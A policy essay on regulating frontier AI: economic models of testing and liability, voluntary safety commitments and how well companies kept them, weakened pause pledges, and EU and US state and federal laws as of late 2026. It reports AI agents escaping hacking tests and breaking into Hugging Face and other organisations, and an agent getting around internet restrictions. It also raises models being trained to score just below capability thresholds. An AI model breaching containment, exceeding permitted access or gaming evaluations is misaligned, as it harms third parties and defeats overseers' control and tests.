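If the chance of harm is 35%, full use has an expected loss of 0.4 in the first period. But it shows for certain whether the technology is harmful, and there is a 65% chance that it is safe and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period. The trial is worthwhile if people can stop afterwards. If they cannot, the damage continues even after they discover it. In that case, the possibility of learning makes optimists more cautious, because they may want to hold back until they know more, and can make mild pessimists bolder.

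The right assumption depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratories work well for products such as drugs and building materials, where a test resembles real use, and less well where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A short trial in a school might show that chatbots make homework harder to assess but miss the benefits of years of personal tutoring. Experts can test whether a chatbot can help someone design a virus before anyone releases the model, so that risk is closer to the laboratory case. A government could sensibly restrict a model until it passes tests for dangerous knowledge, then let schools experiment with it early.

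*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning and proposes a cap on how far a firm may scale up a technology in each period. The government adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. In the model, this gives society the best guaranteed result whatever the firm privately knows, even if the firm is more willing to take risks than society is. The government also has no reason to abandon the cap later, so the policy works without a binding promise. The paper leaves open who should set the cap and how to enforce it.

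Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because people learned a lot from continued scaling and, in the authors' view as of June 2026, it had not caused significant harm. The point about learning is fair, but the lack of harm is weak evidence about whether the risk was worth taking. Even an accident with a 2.4% chance of happening each year has about a 93% chance of not happening over three years.

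### When developer and regulator disagree

If developers had to pay for all the harm they caused, a legislature might not need to decide in advance what is safe. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that measures applied after harm occurs, especially liability, do better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. That would be a reason to let the technology develop before restricting it.

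*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows why liability may fail when the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. Suppose a release would earn the developer $50 million. The regulator expects it to do $100 million of harm to other people, while the developer expects only $20 million. Even if the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would expect to come out $30 million ahead, so it would release the product.

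The government could instead tax a release beforehand, based on its own estimate of the harm. A high enough tax can stop a release, but it can't get every developer to run a test of the right size, because optimistic developers expect more from a successful test than pessimistic ones do. The government could adjust the tax to each developer's beliefs, but it can't observe those beliefs, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be pessimistic.

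Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend a two-stage rule. The regulator first allows a full release or limits it to a set number of test users. After seeing the results, it approves the product or orders the developer to withdraw it. The rule works whatever the developer believes, and even if the harm could exceed what the developer can pay. More than 50 financial regulators already use a version of it, known as a regulatory sandbox, in which firms test new products on a limited number of customers. The legislature has to give the regulator these powers early, but the regulator can wait for test results before deciding on each product.

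The model measures welfare using the regulator's beliefs, so the regulator is right by assumption. In practice, the rule protects the public if developers are too optimistic, but it blocks useful products if regulators are too fearful. If a release is irreversible, the recommendation is instead to simply allow or forbid it. Guerreiro and colleagues represent irreversibility by giving the future no weight, so learning from a test has no value. In Gans's model, by contrast, limited use can be worthwhile even when nobody can stop it later.

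Han and colleagues suggest a way to regulate without estimating the risk first. In their model, pairs of developers race for a large prize, and precautions cost money and slow a developer down. A disaster wipes out the winnings of a developer that skipped precautions. If careless developers move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, the results fall into three zones.

| Chance that carelessness causes a disaster | What is best for the developers as a group | What they do if left alone |
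|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skip precautions | Skip precautions |
| 33% to 78% | Take precautions | Skip precautions |
| Above 78% | Take precautions | Take precautions |

Only the middle zone needs a remedy. Penalising everyone who skips precautions would help there, but it would also discourage worthwhile risks in the top row, and early in a technology's life nobody knows which row applies. Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to sign a safety agreement, and penalise only those that sign it and break it. The signers that do well take precautions only if their rival has also signed, so they don't lose the race to a careless rival. In the simulations, agreements spread in much of the middle zone, while developers in the low-risk zone don't sign and remain free to take risks. If penalties are weak, some developers sign the agreement and then break it.

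In the model, a disaster wipes out the careless developer's winnings but harms nobody outside the race, so a 30% chance of disaster can count as low and acceptable. The public would accept only a lower risk, so voluntary commitments look better in the model than they would if it included other people. Making such commitments enforceable is more useful for harms that fall mainly on the developers, or as a temporary measure that a legislature could adopt before it knows enough to write its own safety rules.

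### Acting before the facts are in

A legislature can also make the timing of a law matter less, for example by giving an agency powers in advance. It decides early who may act and on what subject, and the agency writes the detailed rule once it knows more. In the break-even example, an agency that needed six months instead of two years could wait until the risk reached 1.7% instead of 0.6% before starting, and would then know more about what to require. The agency needs experts as well as legal authority before an emergency. Gans discusses a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for the government to license private regulators that compete to meet targets it sets. He sees this as a kind of insurance, because the regulators would be ready to respond when harms became clear, though he notes that the industry might capture them.

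The strongest objection to advance powers is that the agency may not use them. The offshore drilling regulator waited 17 years to use its authority to make the industry's safety practice compulsory. During such a delay, legislators may think they have dealt with the problem, and the industry can lobby officials while the public isn't paying attention.

A trigger leaves less for officials to decide. The legislature writes the duty now, but the duty applies only when a specified event occurs. A capability trigger might require strict security for any AI model that can carry out a cyberattack without human help. If no model reaches that capability for ten years, the duty costs developers little until then. An incident trigger might require outside inspections after an accident above a certain size.

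A capability trigger requires somebody to measure the capability, and developers know most about how to do that. A developer could design an easy test, or train its model to score just below the threshold. Independent testers would help, but a test that is good today may miss dangers that nobody has thought of yet. An incident trigger is harder to manipulate, although firms have a reason to hide incidents. But it does nothing to prevent the first accident, which may do permanent damage. The legislature could use near misses as the trigger instead, provided that firms have to report them.

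Expiry dates limit the cost of a bad law. Suppose the design error would cost $3 billion every year until the legislature corrected it. If the law expired after five years, the error would cost at most about $13 billion in present value, compared with $60 billion if it were permanent. For an accident with permanent damage, the break-even risk falls from 2.4% to about 0.5%, so the legislature can justify acting sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports a related policy of banning the technology only in the most dangerous industries and only until a set date, by which time people should know more about the risk.

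But an expiry date can also end a good law. Opponents only have to block its renewal, which is usually easier than repealing it, and by then the industry may be larger and richer. Firms that expect the law to lapse may also put off expensive safety improvements. And if nobody studies the technology in the meantime, the legislature will know no more on the expiry date than when it passed the law. It could require the agency to publish an evaluation a year before that date, or have the law extend automatically until the evaluation is complete.

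Legislatures can also require disclosure before they impose other duties. Developers might have to publish their safety tests and report accidents, but remain free to decide how to make their products safe. These reports would reduce the ignorance that makes early laws risky. If a few years of reports reduced the chance of a design error from 40% to 5%, waiting another year would be worth only $0.15 billion, and the break-even risk would fall to 0.3%. Mistakes in a reporting law also tend to do less harm than mistakes in a law that specifies how products must be built.

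However, developers can't disclose what they don't know. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the main problem is that neither the developer nor the regulator knows how harmful the product will be, so someone has to test it. A law that only requires developers to publish existing results may, like liability, discourage them from looking for bad ones, so it should also require specific tests. Even then, reports alone don't restrain anyone, and if a government keeps asking for another year of data, an accident may happen before it acts.

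Some of these weaknesses are easier to fix together. Compulsory tests and incident reports would provide the data needed for a trigger. The legislature could give an agency emergency powers that expire after five years unless renewed, and require it to explain every year why it has or hasn't used them. This requirement would not force the agency to act, but it would make 17 years of inaction harder to overlook.

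## Frontier AI since 2023: commitments, breaches and laws

A legislature can require companies to report accidents long before it knows how they should build their products. California adopted such a requirement for the largest AI developers in September 2025, 26 months after some of them made their first joint safety promises to a government. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union has begun to enforce its own. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no general AI safety law.

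### Three years of promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to eight commitments at the White House's request. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to look for flaws by attacking their own models, to share information about dangers, to publish what their models could and couldn't do, and to guard their model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

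The July version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so it did not apply to a company that only matched its rivals. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, which made the pledge, at least on paper, a step towards a law.

In connection with a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies went further than the previous round of commitments and promised to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the most demanding part, a promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company could not keep the risk below its threshold. A company gives up very little by publishing a document, but it could lose its lead by keeping that promise.

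Some companies already had such policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced one, more than half of them that year, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The policies deal mainly with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act on their own.

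On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asks for a month's access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter urging the White House to release the framework for these reviews. The White House had kept the framework confidential, so outsiders could not check whether companies were following it.

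The latest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of it. The AI companies have promised outside checks after three years, whereas the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme took 13 years to add them.

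But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord names no common evaluator or test, so each company can choose who examines it and how, and nobody can fine a company that stops.

### How the companies scored on the 2023 commitments

The White House created no system for monitoring the 2023 commitments, so researchers built one. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* split the eight commitments into 30 specific promises and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had kept them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%.

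| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a body that shares information | 16 |
| Report unsuitable uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Use such a body to share information about risks | 7 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Test for every type of risk on the White House's list | 2 |
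| Give trust and safety teams real power | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Private rewards explain the top row, since describing what a model can do also advertises it. They explain the results for security less well. Weights are among a developer's most valuable property, so it has strong commercial reasons to guard them, yet companies averaged only 17% for protecting weights, and 11 scored zero. (The study also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores work out at 17%.) Many of the zeros probably reflect secrecy about security, or that some signatories hardly develop models.

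A zero therefore means that the researchers found no adequate public proof that the company kept its promise, though it may have done so. Two researchers scored every company separately and disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 decisions, often because they could not tell what a vague promise required. A journalist or customer would have had even more trouble holding a company to such a promise.

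Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, averaged 74%, and the other companies averaged 41%. The Forum publishes guidance that may have helped its members comply. But its six members are large companies that build their own models and already published a lot about them, so they might have scored well without the guidance. The study also can't show how much the commitments affected any company's behaviour.

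### The newest grades

The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where a C is 2 points and a B is 3.

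Six of the nine companies got an F for existential safety, and none did better than a D+. The best grade in the institute's 2025 index was a D, so a year of new safety frameworks had barely raised the top grade. A company could keep all its commitments and still fail, because the grades reflect the reviewers' own view of what safety requires.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which didn't answer the institute's survey, told Axios that the index penalises developers that let anyone download their models. It argued that customers can add their own safeguards to such models and outsiders can examine them. This is a fair complaint about some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no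 full safety framework, despite promising to publish one when it signed the Seoul commitments.

### Too few members, and members that don't comply

AI developers have had less trouble than most industries in getting companies to join voluntary standards. Every leading American developer has signed at least one of the pledges. The main gaps are abroad, where DeepSeek and Alibaba signed neither the 2023 nor the 2024 commitments. The 2026 accord has only six signatories, all American. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, though both had signed in 2023. Even one capable company outside the standard matters for weakest-link risks, such as AI models helping people with weapons.

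Non-compliance is clearest with the Seoul commitments, because anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. The companies had promised to do so by February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories, still hadn't in November 2025. One of the three, Zhipu (now Z.ai), still hadn't published one when the institute's reviewers checked in mid-2026.

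A missed deadline carried no penalty. It also seems to have done little harm to the eight companies' reputations, perhaps because customers choose a model for its price and abilities and have never heard of the Seoul commitments.

### Standards that ask too little, and standards that weaken

The frameworks that companies did publish often commit them to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 of them against 65 criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores were low. Many commitments were too vague for a reader to predict what the company would do in a given situation, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. Stelling and her colleagues, who work for the non-profit SaferAI, acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field this young.

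Anthropic's policy is an example of a standard that has weakened. Anthropic originally promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise and relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

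The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four had made their conduct depend on what competitors do. All four had signed the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't control, which had no exception for developers with close rivals.

The race models explain why a company might want such an exception. But a pledge that lapses whenever a rival is close will lapse just when developers are most tempted to cut corners. It also lets each developer use the others as an excuse.

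### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, a group of AI agents escaped onto the open internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and software. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and said the test had prompted the models to attempt advanced attacks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

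Other incidents soon came to light. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses two more cases involving OpenAI, one at the software library RubyGems in May and one at an Australian government health portal in June.

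These incidents mostly show that the standards required too little. The 2023 commitments called for companies to test their models for dangerous hacking skills, and the companies were doing so, but no shared commitment specified how securely they had to seal off the tests. Most of the earlier promises covered what a company would do before it released a model, but these incidents happened during testing. The September accord partly fills this gap by calling for companies to make sure their models don't break into other systems.

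The companies made changes without waiting for a law. In August OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted its outside hacking tests and suspended riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models until it had added safeguards.

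Pausing slowed these companies in a close race, which is evidence that developers sometimes restrain themselves. But each company decided when to stop and restart, and its rivals were free to carry on. The pauses also came after the break-ins, and by then Congress was considering several new bills, so it is impossible to tell how much the companies were responding to the break-ins and how much to the threat of legislation.

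In a letter to senators on 16 September, however, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other advocacy groups said that the companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models. They asked for binding government standards, because under voluntary disclosure the companies decide what to reveal.

### What the law now requires

| Law | Enacted | In force | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
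| EU AI Act | June 2024 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, with faster incident reports and a new oversight office |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2028 for most duties | Pay for an independent safety audit every year |

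The European law is the strictest. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce serious risks, not only to describe them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act's incident rule may still leave out much of what happened that summer. It requires developers to report serious incidents, defined as those that cause harm such as a death, grave damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, so a break-in that causes no such harm may not count. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident and has not said whether it reported the Australian one. The institute wants regulators to read the definition more broadly and to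 give developers better reasons to report voluntarily.

California's law requires a developer to publish a report on each new frontier model before release that includes the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks. The developer must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, as Brookings explains. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill exactly a year before he signed this one.

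New York's legislature originally passed a bill that differed more from California's law, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the two close together. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI Laws*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) call the remaining differences "minor but meaningful". One is that New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

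Illinois added an audit requirement that no other state has. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for the audits, safety frameworks and incident reports. A ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk takes effect a year earlier. The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously, with OpenAI's support.

All three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the equivalent European threshold of 10²⁵. Their heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Only a handful of models exceeded the American threshold in mid-2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, so the laws could cover only a handful of developers. Analysts expected about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200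 by 2030. Each law covers models that people in the state can use, so a developer cannot escape it just by moving its offices.

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three laws and also finds that they centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Bailey considers this the right way to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This approach also turns the companies' voluntary policies into something a government can enforce.

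The laws cover every developer above the thresholds, so none can avoid them by declining to sign. Fines and audits also make it riskier for a company to ignore its own framework. But the company still writes that framework, and if it is as vague as those Stelling and colleagues examined, the company may pass an audit while doing almost nothing.

The state laws also don't stop a company from weakening its promises. California's law had been in force for nearly eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The law lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change, which informs the public sooner but doesn't make a pledge harder to abandon.

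### What Congress might add

The most comprehensive federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with the strictest duties for the largest developers. A new official in the Commerce Department could license the auditors. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. None of the three state laws gives a government that power.

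The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, is narrower. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

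Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies to systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured tests. The attack began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The European law and this bill were both written mainly for products that customers already use, but the worst incidents so far have begun in developers' own tests.

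Federal preemption has been the hardest issue. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counts 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, only slightly fewer than a year before. But they came from 29 states instead of 39, so federal pressure may have discouraged some states.

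As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The outline also adds audits of systems that help build their successors.

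Technology companies fear that a federal minimum would leave them with a different law in every state. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the industry association CCIA's estimate that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA's economist expects from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

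For frontier developers, the problem is smaller than one would expect from the number of state laws. The three frontier laws are deliberately similar, and Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that each lets a developer meet some duties by following an equivalent federal standard. The case for preemption is stronger for the many state laws on other uses of AI, because their definitions and duties differ more.

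### Who wants a law

OpenAI opposed California's SB 53 before it became law. On 9 September 2026, the company asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including common tests, independent assessment, incident reports and a check on a model's alignment before release. Stanciuc (2026) observes in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that a company that asks for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

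OpenAI endorsed an Illinois law that puts its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which is evidence against the idea that OpenAI mainly wanted to burden start-ups. But OpenAI's largest rivals are above that threshold. And with three states already regulating it, OpenAI had less to lose from a federal law than it did in 2025.

Amodei called for slower development on 12 September. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed. Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said the companies could regulate themselves and slow down if they wanted to, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Johnson overlooked the fact that none of the companies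 wants to slow down alone.

Some Republicans disagreed with the President. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was working on an AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a federal testing programme with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. But the law firm Buchanan reported that the Senate Commerce Committee had already postponed work on its AI bills in July because its members could not agree.

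In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. The new majorities take office in January 2027.

The Democrats can bring a bill to a vote but may not be able to enact one. Ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, so they would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives if every member voted. The President could therefore still block a bill despite the change of majority, unless it attracts wide Republican support or he accepts it as part of a larger bargain.

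AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers still had no clear agreement on what a federal AI law should contain or whether it should override state laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a discussion in Washington that week at which a Republican state legislator from Utah, an industry lobbyist and a privacy advocate disagreed about preemption, but none predicted a comprehensive law within a year. Supporters of regulation are more hopeful than they were in 2025, partly because state laws now put pressure on Congress.

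### How long the voluntary period lasted

The White House commitments of 21 July 2023 were the first joint standard, so that date is the natural start for measuring how long the voluntary standard lasted. The start of the response lag is less clear, so the table measures it from two dates. The first is July 2024, when *MIT Technology Review* asked the original signatories what they had done and found less evidence of progress on sharing information and public reporting than on testing and watermarks. The second is August 2025, when the study that scored all 16 companies appeared.

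| Jurisdiction | Life of the standard | Lag from July 2024 | Lag from August 2025 | Phase-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 11 months | None | None | 2 years 2 months |
| California | 2 years 2 months | 1 year 2 months | Under 2 months | 3 months |
| New York | 2 years 5 months | 1 year 5 months | 4 months | 1 year |
| Illinois | 2 years 11 months | Almost 2 years | 11 months | 1 year 6 months for most duties |
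| United States, no law yet | 3 years 4 months so far | 2 years 4 months so far | 1 year 4 months so far | None yet |

These lifespans are much shorter than those of the six replaced standards examined earlier, which had a median of about 14 years and a minimum of five. The small number of AI developers can't explain the difference by itself, because there were only nine cigarette makers. Legislatures were already worried about AI, and several developers were publicly warning about it themselves.

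The comparison is generous in treating state laws as equivalent to the national or European rules that ended the six earlier cases. By the standard of those cases, law has not yet replaced the American voluntary commitments. Differing state laws may still lead AI developers to accept a federal rule, as they led the railroads to do.

Europe's 11 months are even less comparable. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the White House commitments, although lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models later. European governments gave the Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened, so the Seoul promises could not have delayed it. At most, they gave developers an early start on documents the law would soon require.

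The response lags may not measure responses to broken commitments. California's legislature was already considering SB 53 when the 2025 study came out, so the gap of less than two months is a coincidence. Legislators may have acted because the models were improving quickly, whether or not the companies were keeping their promises.

The state laws also adopted only the parts of the voluntary standards that deal with publishing frameworks and reporting dangers. None of them requires a company to stop if it can't control a model's risks, which was the most important promise made in Seoul. In the United States, that promise is still voluntary where companies haven't already abandoned it.

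California's three-month phase-in makes sense because the largest developers already had safety frameworks and could comply by revising documents. The electricity industry's early work on its standards similarly helped the grid law take effect. Voluntary policies seem to have prepared the way for transparency laws. There is much less sign that they have done so for laws about when companies must stop, because companies have been removing their promises to stop instead of testing them.

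The attack on Hugging Face provides a clearer date from which to measure the federal government's response. By early December 2026, less than five months had passed since OpenAI disclosed the attack. The closest precedent is the 2003 blackout, when Congress had bills ready but no agency could yet enforce standards. A law followed two years later. The same lag would put a federal AI law in July 2028, but the blackout disrupted millions of lives, and most Americans never noticed the attack on Hugging Face.
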